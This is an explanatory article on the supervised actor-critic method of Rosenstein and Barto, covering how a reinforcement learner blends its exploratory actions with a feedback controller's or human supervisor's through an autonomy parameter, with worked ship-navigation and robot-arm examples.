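# Supervised actor-critic learning: steering a reinforcement learner's exploration with a feedback controller or a human supervisor

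## Learning by trial and error with an actor and a critic

A supervised actor-critic is a program that learns a control task, such as moving a robot arm, by trial and error while sharing control with a supervisor. The supervisor may be a simple automatic controller that already does the job passably, or a person. Michael Rosenstein and Andrew Barto, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed the design in three documents: a technical report, *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (2002); Rosenstein's doctoral dissertation, *Learning to Exploit Dynamics for Robot Motor Coordination* (2003); and a conference paper on robot arms, *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller* (2004).

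The program uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves its behaviour from numerical scores, without examples of the right answer. Rosenstein and Barto first tried their design on a simulated ship that has to cross a current and reach a goal in the shortest time. This problem is enough to introduce the field's few basic terms.

### States, rewards and values

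The *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the ship, it is a position given by two coordinates. The *action* is what the learner chooses, here a heading. The *environment* is everything that responds to the action, in this case the water, the hull and the goal. After each step, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The ship receives −1 for every time step, so the quickest voyage earns the largest total reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the learner tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole trip.

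Rewards arrive one at a time, whereas a good heading may pay off only much later. Reinforcement learning deals with this through the *value function*, V(s), the total reward that the learner can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much; with γ = 1, which Rosenstein and Barto used for the ship, delay makes no difference. Values in neighbouring states have to agree with one another. If r is the reward for the next step and s′ the state to which it leads, then

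V(s) = the expected value of r + γ·V(s′).

The learner does not have the true values, only estimates, and it improves them by checking each one against what happens a step later. The discrepancy is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s).

The error δ is positive when things go better than the estimate predicted and negative when they go worse. Rosenstein started the ship's estimates at −1000 in every state. On the first step of the first trial, δ = −1 + (−1000) − (−1000) = −1, because the ship received a reward of −1 and moved to a state with the same estimated value. The trial ends at the goal, so no further reward can follow and the goal's value is 0. The error on the step that enters the goal is therefore δ = −1 + 0 − (−1000) = 999.

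The learner corrects its estimate by only a fraction of the error. Rosenstein set that fraction, the step size, at 0.3. In a simplified version where the learner stores one number per state and updates it after every time step, the first trial raises the estimate for the state just before the goal from −1000 to −700.3. The estimate for the state before that one is −1000.3 after the first trial. If the ship takes the same route on the second trial, the error there is −1 − 700.3 + 1000.3 = 299, and the estimate rises to −910.6. The effect of reaching the goal spreads backwards in this way from trial to trial, until the estimates for the last states on the route are close to their true values of −1, −2, −3 and so on. Rosenstein sped this up with *eligibility traces*, a fading record of recently visited states that lets one error correct several earlier estimates at once.

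### Two structures instead of one

An actor-critic keeps its value estimates in one structure, the *critic*, and its policy in another, the *actor*, which takes in a state and outputs an action. Barto helped introduce this division in 1983, with Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson. The critic uses the TD error to correct its estimate of the state's value, and also passes this error to the actor as an evaluation of the action just tried.

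An actor or a critic can work alone, though less well. Konda and Tsitsiklis compared these approaches with their combination in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Actor-only methods adjust the policy directly from simulated performance, but their estimates of which way to adjust it can vary widely, and they start each estimate afresh when the policy changes, so little experience accumulates. Critic-only methods may approximate the values well but still have no reliable guarantee that the resulting policy is nearly optimal. In an actor-critic method, the critic accumulates experience, and the actor uses it to adjust the policy in a direction that improves it.

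Rosenstein and Barto had a more practical reason for using a separate actor. Q-learning, a well-known method without one, learns a value for each combination of state and action, then picks the action with the highest value. This is easy with three possible actions, but a heading or a joint speed can take any value within a range, and the search for the best one must be repeated at every decision. If each joint of an arm has 21 possible speeds, the learner must compare 441 combinations for two joints and about 1.8 billion for seven. More efficient searches exist, but an actor needs no search because it computes the action directly from the state.

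The second advantage, on which the whole supervised design depends, is that an outside party can correct the policy directly because it has its own structure. The outside party supplies a state and the action to take in it, and no one has to work out the action's value first. Rosenstein contrasted this with most earlier work on adding advice to reinforcement learning, in which researchers either trained the learner on examples in a separate phase beforehand or built the advice into the value function, so that it affected the policy only indirectly.

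### Exploration and its price

The action the actor outputs for a state is the *greedy action*, written aA. A learner that always took this action would find out little beyond how good its current policy is, so it must sometimes try a different action without knowing whether the result will be better.

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, explain why even a clever learner cannot avoid exploring. They give the example of a person walking about with a mobile phone, looking for a good signal. Each reading measures the signal at the present spot, but doesn't show where the best spot is or even which direction to walk. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, because the name is recognisable by itself. To know that one spot has a better signal than another, however, a person has to try both. The same applies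 to headings and joint speeds. A learner without prior knowledge must take some inferior actions to discover that they are inferior.

With real-valued actions, this variety usually comes from adding random noise. The *exploratory action*, aE, is the greedy action plus a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. For the ship, the curve had a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so about two headings in three fell within 10 degrees of the greedy one. The actor then shifts its policy for that state towards the action it tried if the TD error is positive, and away from it if the error is negative.

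The only drawback of trial and error on a computer is the time it takes. On a physical machine, learning can take prohibitively long, and the system's behaviour while it learns can carry unacceptable risks. Rosenstein and Barto opened their 2004 paper with these two difficulties, which they gave as the reason most large applications at the time used simulated systems.

Rosenstein and Barto's simulated arm illustrates the first difficulty. Its task required one joint to turn through 225 degrees at no more than 0.5 radians per second, which takes nearly 8 seconds. The experiment ran for 5,000 trials, which on real hardware would take about eleven hours of continuous motion, plus the time needed to return the arm to its starting position. The learner had a supervisor's help, and they considered the task virtually impossible for reinforcement learning alone. They also noted that some robot problems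 may allow only 10 or 20 trials.

The same arm illustrates the second difficulty. At the start, its actor output a speed of zero in every state, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 radian per second, twice the speed limit. The program clipped faster commands to the limit, so the untrained actor on its own would have driven each joint at full speed, in a random direction, in about six decisions out of ten. This does no harm in simulation, but a real arm may strike its own base, a table or a person. Smaller noise makes each trial gentler but tends to increase the number of trials, because it gives the learner less variety to learn from.

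### Controllers that already work

Engineers have long controlled ships and robot arms without any learning. Their standard tool is the *feedback controller*, a fixed rule that repeatedly measures the state, compares it with the desired one, and issues a command meant to reduce the difference. The ship's supervisor was a very simple feedback controller. At every decision, it measured the ship's position and pointed the bow straight at the goal. If the current pushed the ship off course, the next heading took account of the new position.

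A controller of this kind is called *stable* here if it reliably brings the system to the goal and brings it back after a disturbance. This guarantee usually holds only from a limited set of states, which control engineers call the *region of attraction*. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance* (2019) suggests that a learner could explore freely inside this region, because the controller can take over and steady the system when needed.

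*Sub-optimal* here means that the controller takes longer than necessary to reach the goal. Steering straight for the goal took the ship 1,111 seconds, whereas the optimal policy, which can be derived mathematically for this problem, takes 536.6 seconds. Below the goal, where the ship starts, the current flows away from the goal at almost twice the ship's speed, so a ship pointed at the goal at first drifts further away. The fastest route crosses this current as soon as possible and then rides the opposite current on the far side. A rule based only on the direction of the goal cannot produce this route.

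Whether a controller is sub-optimal also depends on what the reward measures. The supervisor in the robot arm experiment moved the joints in a straight line to their target angles at top speed, so no policy could have been faster within the speed limits. But Rosenstein and Barto scored the arm on effort, the total torque its motors had to exert, and by that measure the straight line left room for improvement. In practice, a designer can often quickly write a rule that works, while the best rule depends on details of gravity, friction or current that nobody has modeled accurately but that a learner can pick up by trial and error.

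### Scores and corrections

Such a supervisor gives the learner information that reward cannot. In their 2002 report, Rosenstein and Barto illustrated the difference with the example of a young child learning to throw a ball to a parent. The child throws repeatedly, but never in quite the same way, which the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein called "repetition without repetition". The child can judge each throw by whether the ball arrives. This is *evaluative feedback*, which indicates how good the attempt was but not what the arm should have done instead. The parent may also explain what went wrong or demonstrate a better throw. This is *error feedback*, which gives the child something to compare the attempt with, and therefore a direction in which to change.

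Real feedback usually mixes evaluation with correction. As Rosenstein and Barto pointed out, a ball that lands too far to the left carries some directional information, and a parent's tone of voice can convey praise along with the correction. In the learning program, the two are easy to distinguish. The TD error is a single number, such as −1 or 999, which the program has to combine with a record of the noise to work out which way to turn. The *supervisory error* is the difference aS − aA between the supervisor's action and the actor's. If the supervisor proposes a heading of 150 degrees where the actor would have steered 120, the error is 30 degrees, which gives both the direction and the size of the correction.

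Neither signal can replace the other. Barto and Dietterich observe that any task with known right answers can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by treating the size of the mistake as a penalty, but this discards information and makes the task harder. The reverse is generally impossible, because a score does not contain the right answer. An actor that learned only from corrections would at best become a copy of its supervisor, and the ship would still take 1,111 seconds. Rosenstein therefore used evaluation to improve the skill, and the error signal as a standard of correctness that keeps performance at a certain level in the meantime.

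At each step, the supervised actor-critic sends the environment a blend of the actor's exploratory action and the supervisor's action. The actor then adjusts its policy using both the critic's TD error and the supervisory error.

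## The supervisor, the blended action and the actor's share of control

A supervisor can influence an actor-critic in three ways, which Rosenstein and Barto call shaping, nominal control and exploration. In shaping, the supervisor adds rewards to those from the environment, so that good actions stand out sooner from bad ones. For example, the ship's supervisor could give a small extra reward whenever the bow points towards the goal. This makes the task easier but also changes it, because the bow does not point at the goal on the fastest route across the current. The supervisor therefore has to withdraw the extra reward as the actor improves.

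In nominal control, the supervisor sends actions directly to the environment, for instance to override a bad command from the actor. In exploration, the supervisor changes what the actor tries by hinting at which actions look promising or unpromising in the current state. Rosenstein and Barto use both and leave the designer's reward unchanged, so there is no added reward to withdraw later.

### The composite action

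The supervisor can be a controller, a person or, as Rosenstein notes, expert knowledge written as logical rules. It may perceive the situation quite differently from the actor. The learner sees only the supervisor's actions, not the rule or reasoning behind them.

A component called the *gain scheduler* combines the actor's and the supervisor's proposals into the *composite action*:

a = k·aE + (1 − k)·aS.

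In control engineering, gain scheduling means building one controller for a wide range of conditions by interpolating between several simpler ones. Rosenstein and Barto use the term for blending any two sources of action. The *autonomy parameter* k, a number from 0 to 1, is the actor's share of control.

Suppose the actor's greedy heading is 20 degrees and the noise adds 6, so aE = 26, while the supervisor proposes aS = 50. With k = 0.25, the ship steers 0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 50 = 44 degrees. With k = 0, the supervisor overrides the actor completely and the ship steers 50 degrees, and with k = 1 it steers the actor's 26. On a robot arm, the gain scheduler applies the same formula to the speed of each joint.

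The value of k usually varies from state to state, so within one voyage the ship may sail on its own along a familiar stretch and return to supervision when the current carries it somewhere new. The value of k also sets how much the actor learns from reward and how much from the supervisor's example.

The actor, the supervisor and the gain scheduler together form a single policy, the *composite policy*, and only its actions reach the environment. In the example, the reward is for steering 44 degrees, a heading that neither the actor nor the supervisor proposed. The critic likewise learns the values of the composite policy, not of the actor alone.

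Averaging two actions only works if there are valid actions between them. Backgammon moves have none, so Jensen, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2011), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning in Discrete Environment Domains*, took up a stochastic variant that Rosenstein and Barto had mentioned in a footnote. In this version, k is the probability that the gain scheduler picks the actor's action instead of the supervisor's. With k = 0.25, a ship would steer the actor's 26 degrees at about one decision in four and the supervisor's 50 degrees at the rest. Its average heading would still be 44 degrees, although it would never steer that heading.

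*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching between two parties as a special case of blending in which one party has all the weight at any given moment. It also gives an example of commands that cannot be blended. If a person commands "up", the automatic system commands "right", and the robot can move only in such steps, no single command lies between them.

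### Two safe actions with an unsafe average

Even where the two actions can be averaged, the average may be a bad action. Suppose a rock lies straight ahead of the ship, so that any heading within 15 degrees of straight ahead leads to a collision. The actor steers 30 degrees to the left and the supervisor 30 degrees to the right, and either heading would clear the rock. At k = 0.5 the blended heading is straight ahead, and the ship hits the rock.

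Uneven splits can be dangerous too. If right counts as positive, the composite heading is 30 − 60k degrees, which is within 15 degrees of the rock for every k between 0.25 and 0.75. A gain scheduler that hands over control gradually will produce these headings along the way, unless the actor has first learned to pass the rock on the supervisor's side.

The blended action lies on the straight line between the two proposals. If the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that the line between any two of them stays inside the set, blending two safe actions is safe. An obstacle makes a hole in the set, and the line can run through the hole. This problem is known in research on *shared autonomy*, where a person and an automatic system steer a robot or vehicle together. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, pointed out that a weighted average of two safe trajectories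 can be unsafe, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) confirms this in simulation. It describes an automatic search for situations in which shared autonomy fails. The search found collisions even with a nearly optimal human operator. The human's and the robot's inputs would each have avoided the obstacle on their own, but they sometimes pointed to opposite sides of it.

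Trautman also derived the conditions under which averaging is correct. If one bell curve is centred on the operator's command and another on the action the robot has planned, their product peaks at a weighted average of the two, in which the narrower curve counts for more. In the ship example, k = 0.25 would be the right weight if the curve around the actor's heading had three times the variance of the curve around the supervisor's. But a bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent a party that would accept either side of the rock but not the middle, which is the case in which averaging fails.

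Averaging angles causes a separate problem. Headings of 170 and −170 degrees are only 20 degrees apart and both point almost directly backwards, but their arithmetic mean is 0, which points forwards. Averaging along the shorter arc gives 180 instead. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for a robot's gripper in three dimensions. It averages the gripper's position in the ordinary way but interpolates its orientation along the surface of a sphere.

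Choosing one party's proposed heading avoids both problems within a single step, but not necessarily over many steps. If the gain scheduler makes a new random choice at every decision, the ship may turn left for 25 seconds and then right for 25 seconds, and zigzag towards the rock. A scheduler could prevent this by staying with the same party until the ship is past the obstacle.

### Who sets k

The formula doesn't specify who sets k, and Rosenstein and Barto describe several possibilities. One is for the learning program to set k near 0 whenever it needs help. They compare this to ASK FOR HELP, a method from Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). Clouse's learner estimates a value for each available action and requests advice when these values are too close to clearly favor one action.

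Another possibility is to let the supervisor choose k, for instance by setting it to 0 after losing confidence in the actor. This loosely resembles RATLE, the system described in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996). In RATLE, an observer watches the learner and occasionally writes a suggestion in a simple programming language. The system inserts the suggestion into the learner's utility function, which estimates how good actions are, and the learner refines the suggestion through later experience. The observer decides when to step in, but does not take over the controls as a supervisor does at k = 0.

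A third party can also set k. Rosenstein and Barto suggest that a feedback controller could act as supervisor while a person adjusts k to switch between controller and actor. The person could change k only occasionally, while a new heading goes out every 25 seconds. They would need no skill at steering, but they would have to judge whether the controller or the actor is steering better.

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared such arrangements on the video game Pac-Man. The teacher was a fully trained program with a limited budget of advice, and each piece of advice replaced the student's next move, much like setting k = 0 for one step. The paper tested Clouse's rule and another under which the student asked for help whenever its situation was far from any it had met. The best rule left the decision to the teacher, which stepped in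 only if a wrong move could lose more than 200 points and the student was about to choose a different move from the teacher's. After 200 games, students under this rule averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 under the next best. All the rules beat learning without advice, and the others did not differ significantly from one another.

Amir and colleagues attribute the gap to the teacher's better judgement, since a beginner's value estimates are too poor for it to recognise when a mistake would be serious. To use that judgement, though, the teacher had to watch every move until the budget ran out. When the student first asked for attention and the teacher then decided whether to advise, students learned about as well and the teacher had to watch less. That reduction matters more for a human supervisor, whose attention may be the scarcest resource, than for a trained program, which can watch constantly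 with little difficulty.

### Counting visits

In their experiments with feedback controllers, Rosenstein and Barto set k with an automatic rule, the gain scheduler. It keeps a *state-visitation histogram*, which records how often the system has visited each region, and gives the actor more control in regions visited more often.

For the ship, the record consists of 25 grids laid over the same stretch of water, each slightly offset from the others, with square tiles half a kilometre wide. Every tile stores a number, initially 0. Each position falls in one tile of each grid, and k for that position is the sum of the 25 stored numbers, capped at 1. At the end of each trial, the program adds 0.0008 to every tile the ship passed through, which raises the sum along its route by 25 × 0.0008 = 0.02. A nearby position that shares 15 of its 25 tiles with the route gains 0.012. A position more than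 half a kilometre to the side of the route shares no tiles and gains nothing. The program also multiplies every stored number by 0.999 after each trial, so k slowly falls in places the ship no longer visits.

On the first trial, k is 0 everywhere and the supervisor steers alone. If the ship then passes through a region on every trial, the sum after n trials is

0.02 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999ⁿ⁻¹) = 20 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

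This is 0.18 after 9 trials and 0.995 after 51, so the region reaches full autonomy after about 51 trials. Without the decay, it would take 50.

The loss of autonomy is far slower. If the ship abandons a region when the sum has just reached 1, k halves in about 693 trials, because 0.999⁶⁹³ is 0.5. In a region that the ship has used for longer, the decline may start much later because, as Rosenstein describes the rule, the ceiling of 1 applies to k and not to the stored numbers, whose sum can keep rising towards 20. After 1,000 visits in a row the sum is about 12.6, and the ship would have to stay away for more than 2,500 trials before k fell below 1. The whole ship experiment lasted 2,500 trials, so the leak would have made no difference in such a region.

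Jensen and colleagues explain both halves of the rule. Each visit to a state gives the learner more information about it, so its decisions there become more reliable. If the learner then stops visiting that state, its decisions there can get worse unnoticed, because the actor does not store each state separately and training on the states it visits now can also change its output in others. The supervisor should then regain some control.

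They also found the rule hard to transfer to a larger problem. Their program describes a backgammon position with 196 numbers, far too many for a set of grids. Instead, they collected about 8,000 sample positions from 1,000 games of random play. The 5 per cent that most resemble the current position then serve as its tiles. They considered a neural network as well. Training one to output 1 for positions that come up in play is easy, but the decay would require further training on the enormous number of positions that do not.

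The histogram measures familiarity, and the actor may still handle a familiar state badly. While k is low, the supervisor does most of the steering during a visit, yet the visit counts in full towards the actor's autonomy. The rule relies on the actor copying the supervisor quickly enough to steer well with the control it gains.

When Rosenstein and Barto moved from simulation to a real robot arm, they saved time by raising the increment in k, the actor's share of control, from 0.02 to 0.10. A region then reaches full autonomy in about ten trials. After five trials, k along a regular route would already be about 0.5. If the actor's speed were still at its initial value of zero, blending would reduce a supervisor's command of 0.75 radians per second to 0.375. The arm did slow down in the early trials, and it spent more effort holding itself up against gravity until the actor had learned to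 move.

### Measuring the critic's errors

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, set the weights according to how well the learner predicts what happens next. They mix a learned policy with a conventional controller and express the controller's influence as a number λ. The controller's share of the action is λ/(1 + λ) and the learner's is 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 3 corresponds to k = 0.25. In part of their experiments λ is fixed. In the rest it depends on the size of the TD error:

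λ = λmax · (1 − e^(−C·|δ|)).

The designer tunes the constants C and λmax. The formula uses the error from the previous step because the current one depends on a state the system has not yet reached. With λmax = 9 and C = 0.01, for example, a TD error of 0 gives the actor full control (k = 1), an error of 1 gives k = 0.92, and an error of 100 gives k = 0.15. With these settings, k never falls below 0.1, however large the error. With the histogram, by contrast, the actor's share of control starts at zero.

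The idea comes from a method in control engineering that keeps several controllers, each built on a different model of the system, and gives most weight to the one whose model best fits the system's actual behavior. A reinforcement learner of this type has no model of how the system moves. The only predictions it can check are its value estimates, so the rule uses the TD error. Cheng and colleagues found that the variable weight gave the best policy in a car-racing simulator.

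A critic can predict accurately even when the actor performs badly, for example by predicting that a ship going in circles will go on collecting −1 per step. Because the ship's starting estimates are uniform, the TD error on the first trial stays at about −1 until the ship reaches the goal. With the constants above, the rule would therefore give the actor 92 per cent of the control before it has learned anything about the voyage. On the second trial, the error of 299 near the goal would cut the actor's share to about 10 per cent, just as useful information starts to arrive. Cheng and colleagues did not try their rule on the ship, and different starting values would lead to different errors, but the example shows how much the rule depends on those values.

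Chance can make the rule fail in the opposite direction. In gusty weather, the outcome of a step would differ from even the best possible forecast, so the TD error would remain large and the controller would keep control however good the actor became. Cheng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Neither familiarity nor prediction error compares the actor's action with the supervisor's. The critic in Rosenstein and Barto's design could not compare them either, because it stores only one value per state, for the composite policy. The teacher in the Pac-Man experiments came closer to making this comparison, since it had learned a value for every move and could calculate how much worse a mistaken move would be. A simple controller that points the bow at the goal has no such values, so k has to be set from indirect evidence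 or by a person's judgement.

### Pre-training, filters and residual learning

Pre-training on demonstrations is another way to combine a working controller with a learner. It amounts to setting the autonomy parameter k to 0 for a fixed number of trials and to 1 afterward. The demonstrations have to cover every region the learner may enter later, because the supervisor is no longer there by then. In the supervised actor-critic, the actor copies the supervisor and practices at the same time. It learns the supervisor's policy only for the states that come up, on what Rosenstein calls a "need-to-know basis", and the supervisor takes over again wherever the system enters unfamiliar states. In a pole-balancing task, Cheng and colleagues found that pre-training the learner on their controller worked less well than mixing the two.

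A *safety filter* changes the learner's command only if it would break a rule. Rosenstein and Barto cite an early example by Benbrahim and Franklin, whose two-legged robot had pre-trained controllers, called "guardians", that altered a joint command only when it violated a constraint. A supervisor, by contrast, influences every action as long as k is below 1, whether or not the actor's proposal is dangerous.

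Guler and colleagues combine the two ideas by blending the commands of a human operator and an automatic system, then passing the result through a filter that uses the positions of the obstacles. The filter computes the joint positions that best match the blended command while limiting how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. In a simplified version of their formula, the arm may use up at most a fifth of its remaining clearance in one step. It can therefore move up to 2 centimetres closer if it has 10 centimetres left, up to 2 millimetres closer if it has 1 centimetre left, and no closer once it reaches the edge of the safety margin.

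Such a filter could catch a blended action that would steer the ship onto the rock. Rosenstein and Barto's architecture has no such check after the blend. However, the filter needs an explicit description of what to avoid, and it doesn't help the learner reach the goal. A supervisor doesn't need that description, provided that its own actions happen to avoid the dangers.

*Residual learning* is the closest relative. The controller always acts, and the learner adds a correction to its command. Cheng and colleagues mention a 2018 robot-control study of this type by Johannink and others, who reported improved performance. A little algebra shows how near the two designs are, since the composite action can also be written as

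a = aS + k·(aE − aS).

In the heading example, the blended action is the supervisor's 50 degrees plus a correction of 0.25 × (26 − 50) = −6 degrees. A residual learner would learn the −6 directly and would always need the controller to supply the 50. Rosenstein and Barto's actor learns a complete heading, so at k = 1 it can steer without the controller.

This independence is a disadvantage at the start of learning. An actor that outputs zero pulls every blended command towards a standstill as soon as k rises above 0, which slowed Rosenstein and Barto's robot arm. A residual learner that outputs zero would instead leave the controller's behaviour unchanged.

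## How the actor learns from reward and from the supervisor at once

After every step, the actor makes one small change to its policy. Part of the change comes from reward and part from the supervisor's example, and k sets the proportions.

### Deriving the update

The actor's policy is a formula with adjustable numbers, its *parameters* w. These may be the weights of a neural network or, in the simplest case, a table with one stored heading per state. To learn, the program uses the *gradient* of the policy, ∇πA(s), which measures how a change in each parameter would alter πA(s), the greedy action aA in the present state s. In a table, the gradient is 1 for the present state's entry and 0 for all others, so raising that entry by 2 turns the heading by 2 degrees and changes nothing else. In a neural network, most parameters affect many states, and the gradient spreads the change among the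 parameters according to their influence on the action.

The reward part of the update is

ΔwRL = α·δ·(aE − aA)·∇πA(s).

The step size α was 0.1 in Rosenstein's experiments, and aE − aA is the noise. Suppose the actor steers alone and a slightly larger heading would be better. Noise of +6 degrees might then lead to a TD error of +2, and noise of −6 degrees to a TD error of −2. If the actor stores headings in a table, both outcomes raise the stored heading by 0.1 × 2 × 6 = 1.2 degrees. If the TD error is instead +2 whatever the noise, because the critic underestimated the state's value, the changes are +1.2 and −1.2 degrees. These cancel over many visits, so only the part of the TD error that varies with the noise has a lasting effect.

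The supervised part starts from the squared supervisory error:

E = ½·(aS − aA)².

The supervisor's action doesn't depend on w, so the slope of E with respect to w is −(aS − aA)·∇πA(s). To reduce the error, the program takes a step against the slope:

ΔwSL = α·(aS − aA)·∇πA(s).

This is the usual rule for learning from examples, and it uses neither noise nor the TD error. If the supervisor has full control and its heading differs from the actor's by 30 degrees, the gap shrinks by a tenth at each visit, to 27 degrees, then 24.3, and falls below 3 degrees after 22 visits.

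Rosenstein weights the reward part by k and the supervised part by 1 − k, which gives the complete rule:

w ← w + α·[k·δ·(aE − aA) + (1 − k)·(aS − aA)]·∇πA(s).

At k = 0 the actor only copies, and at k = 1 it learns only from reward.

### One trial from start to finish

At the start of a trial, the program clears the critic's eligibility traces and puts the ship at its starting point. It then repeats the following steps until the ship reaches the goal:

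1. The actor computes its greedy action aA for the present state s and adds noise to get aE.
2. The supervisor proposes aS. The gain scheduler looks up k and computes the composite action from aE and aS.
3. The critic multiplies all its eligibility traces by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast they fade. It then adds the gradient of its value estimate for s.
4. The program carries out the composite action and observes the reward r and the next state s′. The critic computes the TD error δ.
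5. The critic changes each of its own parameters by β·δ times that parameter's trace, where β is its step size.
6. The actor changes w by the rule above, using the same δ and the same k.
7. The next state s′ becomes the present state.

For the ship, γ was 1, λ was 0.7 and β was 0.3. If the critic stores one number per state, the latest state has a trace of 1, the one before it 0.7, the one before that 0.49, and so on. When the ship first enters the goal, the TD error is 999. The estimate for the last state rises by 0.3 × 999 = 299.7, the estimate for the state before it by 209.8, and the estimate for the state ten steps earlier by 8.5. Rosenstein used *replacing* traces, which return to 1 when the ship revisits a state instead of adding up. This keeps the traces from growing when the ship goes in circles.

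The actor has no eligibility traces, so it corrects only its action in the current state. A good heading early in the voyage therefore earns little credit until the critic's estimates have spread back that far. The supervisory error, by contrast, is available from the first step of the first trial.

### Matching the scales

The supervisory error is measured in degrees and the TD error in units of reward. If the designer counted the ship's time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the TD errors would be a thousand times larger, but the supervisory errors would stay the same. Rosenstein and Barto acknowledge in a footnote that the TD error may need an extra scaling factor, which amounts to giving the two parts of the update separate step sizes.

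In the ship task, the reward-based and supervised parts of the actor's update can differ greatly in scale. After the first trial, the simplified critic's estimate for the last state before the goal is −700.3, so the TD error on entering the goal in the second trial is 699.3. With noise of 6 degrees, an actor in full control would change its heading by 0.1 × 699.3 × 6, or about 420 degrees. But k has only reached 0.02 along the route by then, which reduces the change to 8.4 degrees. The supervised part adds 2.9 degrees for a gap of 30 degrees. A low k therefore gives some protection in early trials, when the critic's errors are largest.

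### The older rule and the guardians

The idea of adding a supervisor to an actor-critic is about a decade older than Rosenstein's dissertation. Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, suggested it first, and Benbrahim and Franklin (1997), in *Biped Dynamic Walking Using Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at it independently. According to Rosenstein and Barto, both earlier designs essentially use this rule:

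w ← w + α·δ·[k·(aE − aA) + (1 − k)·(aS − aA)]·∇πA(s).

The only change is that δ multiplies the supervisory error as well as the noise. The bracket equals a − aA, the difference between the composite action and the greedy one. The older rule therefore treats the whole composite action as an experiment. The actor moves towards it if the result is better than expected and away from it if worse.

Benbrahim and Franklin used their version to teach their two-legged robot to walk. The robot had six motorised joints and pushed a cart that kept it from falling sideways. A central controller computed the six joint positions from the time, the step length and the walking period. Four guardians monitored the robot's posture, body height, step height and energy use.

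The posture guardian adjusted the hips and the supporting ankle when the body leaned more than 9 degrees. The height guardian adjusted the supporting knee when the body was more than 2 centimetres from its target height. The program averaged their commands with the central controller's and added noise. The central controller had full control (k = 1) when no guardian was active and half (k = 0.5) when one was. The other two guardians only graded the result, for example with −1 when a foot hit an imaginary obstacle.

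The central controller learned from both the guardians' corrections and their evaluations. The posture guardian was active almost all the time at first, but only about 15 per cent of the time once most of the learning was over. After training in simulation, the real robot walked for less than 3 seconds on average. Benbrahim and Franklin added a cruder posture controller for when the robot leaned more than 18 degrees, and the robot then learned to walk in about three hours of walking time.

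To deal with the problem of scale, their program also keeps a running record of the best and worst reinforcement and converts each new value to a number between about −1 and 1. They point out that if a perfect teacher's actions always earned a 1, their rule would become ordinary supervised learning.

### Which rule to trust

The earlier heading example shows how differently the two rules behave. The greedy heading is 20 degrees, the exploratory heading 26, the supervisor's heading 50 and k is 0.25. With α = 0.1 and a gradient of 1, the actor's heading changes as follows:

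| TD error δ | Newer rule | Older rule |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2.55 degrees | +4.8 degrees |
| 0 | +2.25 degrees | 0 |
| −2 | +1.95 degrees | −4.8 degrees |

Under the newer rule, the supervisor contributes 2.25 degrees in every case, and the TD error adds or subtracts 0.3. Under the older rule, the whole update depends on the TD error. At δ = 0 the actor learns nothing from the supervisor, and at δ = −2 it moves from 20 degrees to 15.2, away from the supervisor's heading. Rosenstein and Barto warn that the older rule can increase the supervisory error in this way, especially early on, when the critic's estimates are poor.

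The ship's first voyage is such a case. The supervisor steers the ship to the goal, but the TD error stays at about −1 until the ship arrives. If the actor's heading differs from the supervisor's by 30 degrees, the older rule moves it 3 degrees further away at each of these steps, while the newer rule moves it 3 degrees closer.

Another weakness of the older rule is that a constant supervisor's influence on the actor averages out to zero once the critic correctly predicts the composite policy's rewards, because the TD errors then average out to zero. A supervisor that acts only occasionally, as the guardians did, can still teach something, because a positive TD error after an intervention suggests that the correction was better than what usually happens in that state.

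The newer rule works badly when the supervisor is wrong. If a heading of 50 degrees leads onto a sandbank, the actor still moves towards that heading after a TD error of −2. In the example, the TD error would have to fall below −15 to turn the actor back, and even then only if the noise had the right sign, because the direction of the reward part's correction depends only on the actor's own noise. With noise of −6 degrees instead of +6, the same bad outcome would push the actor closer to the supervisor's heading. The newer rule can correct for a bad supervisor only indirectly, by letting the actor explore for itself as k rises.

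A designer who trusts the critic more than the supervisor should therefore prefer the older rule and treat the supervisor's proposals as extra exploration, as Rosenstein and Barto suggest. The newer rule suits an untrained critic combined with a supervisor that is known to work, such as a stable feedback controller. Benbrahim and Franklin had already based the choice on the teacher: they allowed plain supervised learning from reliable, accurate guardians and used the multiplied rule for the others.

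### When the supervisor undoes the learning

Even a good supervisor can set back the actor's learning late in training. In their 2002 report, Rosenstein and Barto admit that a supervisor's input "can quickly undo any progress" the actor has made through reward.

Under the update rule, one correction from the supervisor can move the actor further than one successful experiment. Suppose the actor has learned from reward to steer 80 degrees in some state, and the supervisor then overrides it with 50. At k = 0, the actor's heading falls by 3 degrees in a single step. A successful experiment at full autonomy, with noise of 6 degrees and a TD error of 2, moves it by only 1.2 degrees. The steps from reward also tend to shrink as the critic's predictions improve, whereas the steps towards the supervisor's heading depend only on the gap between the two headings.

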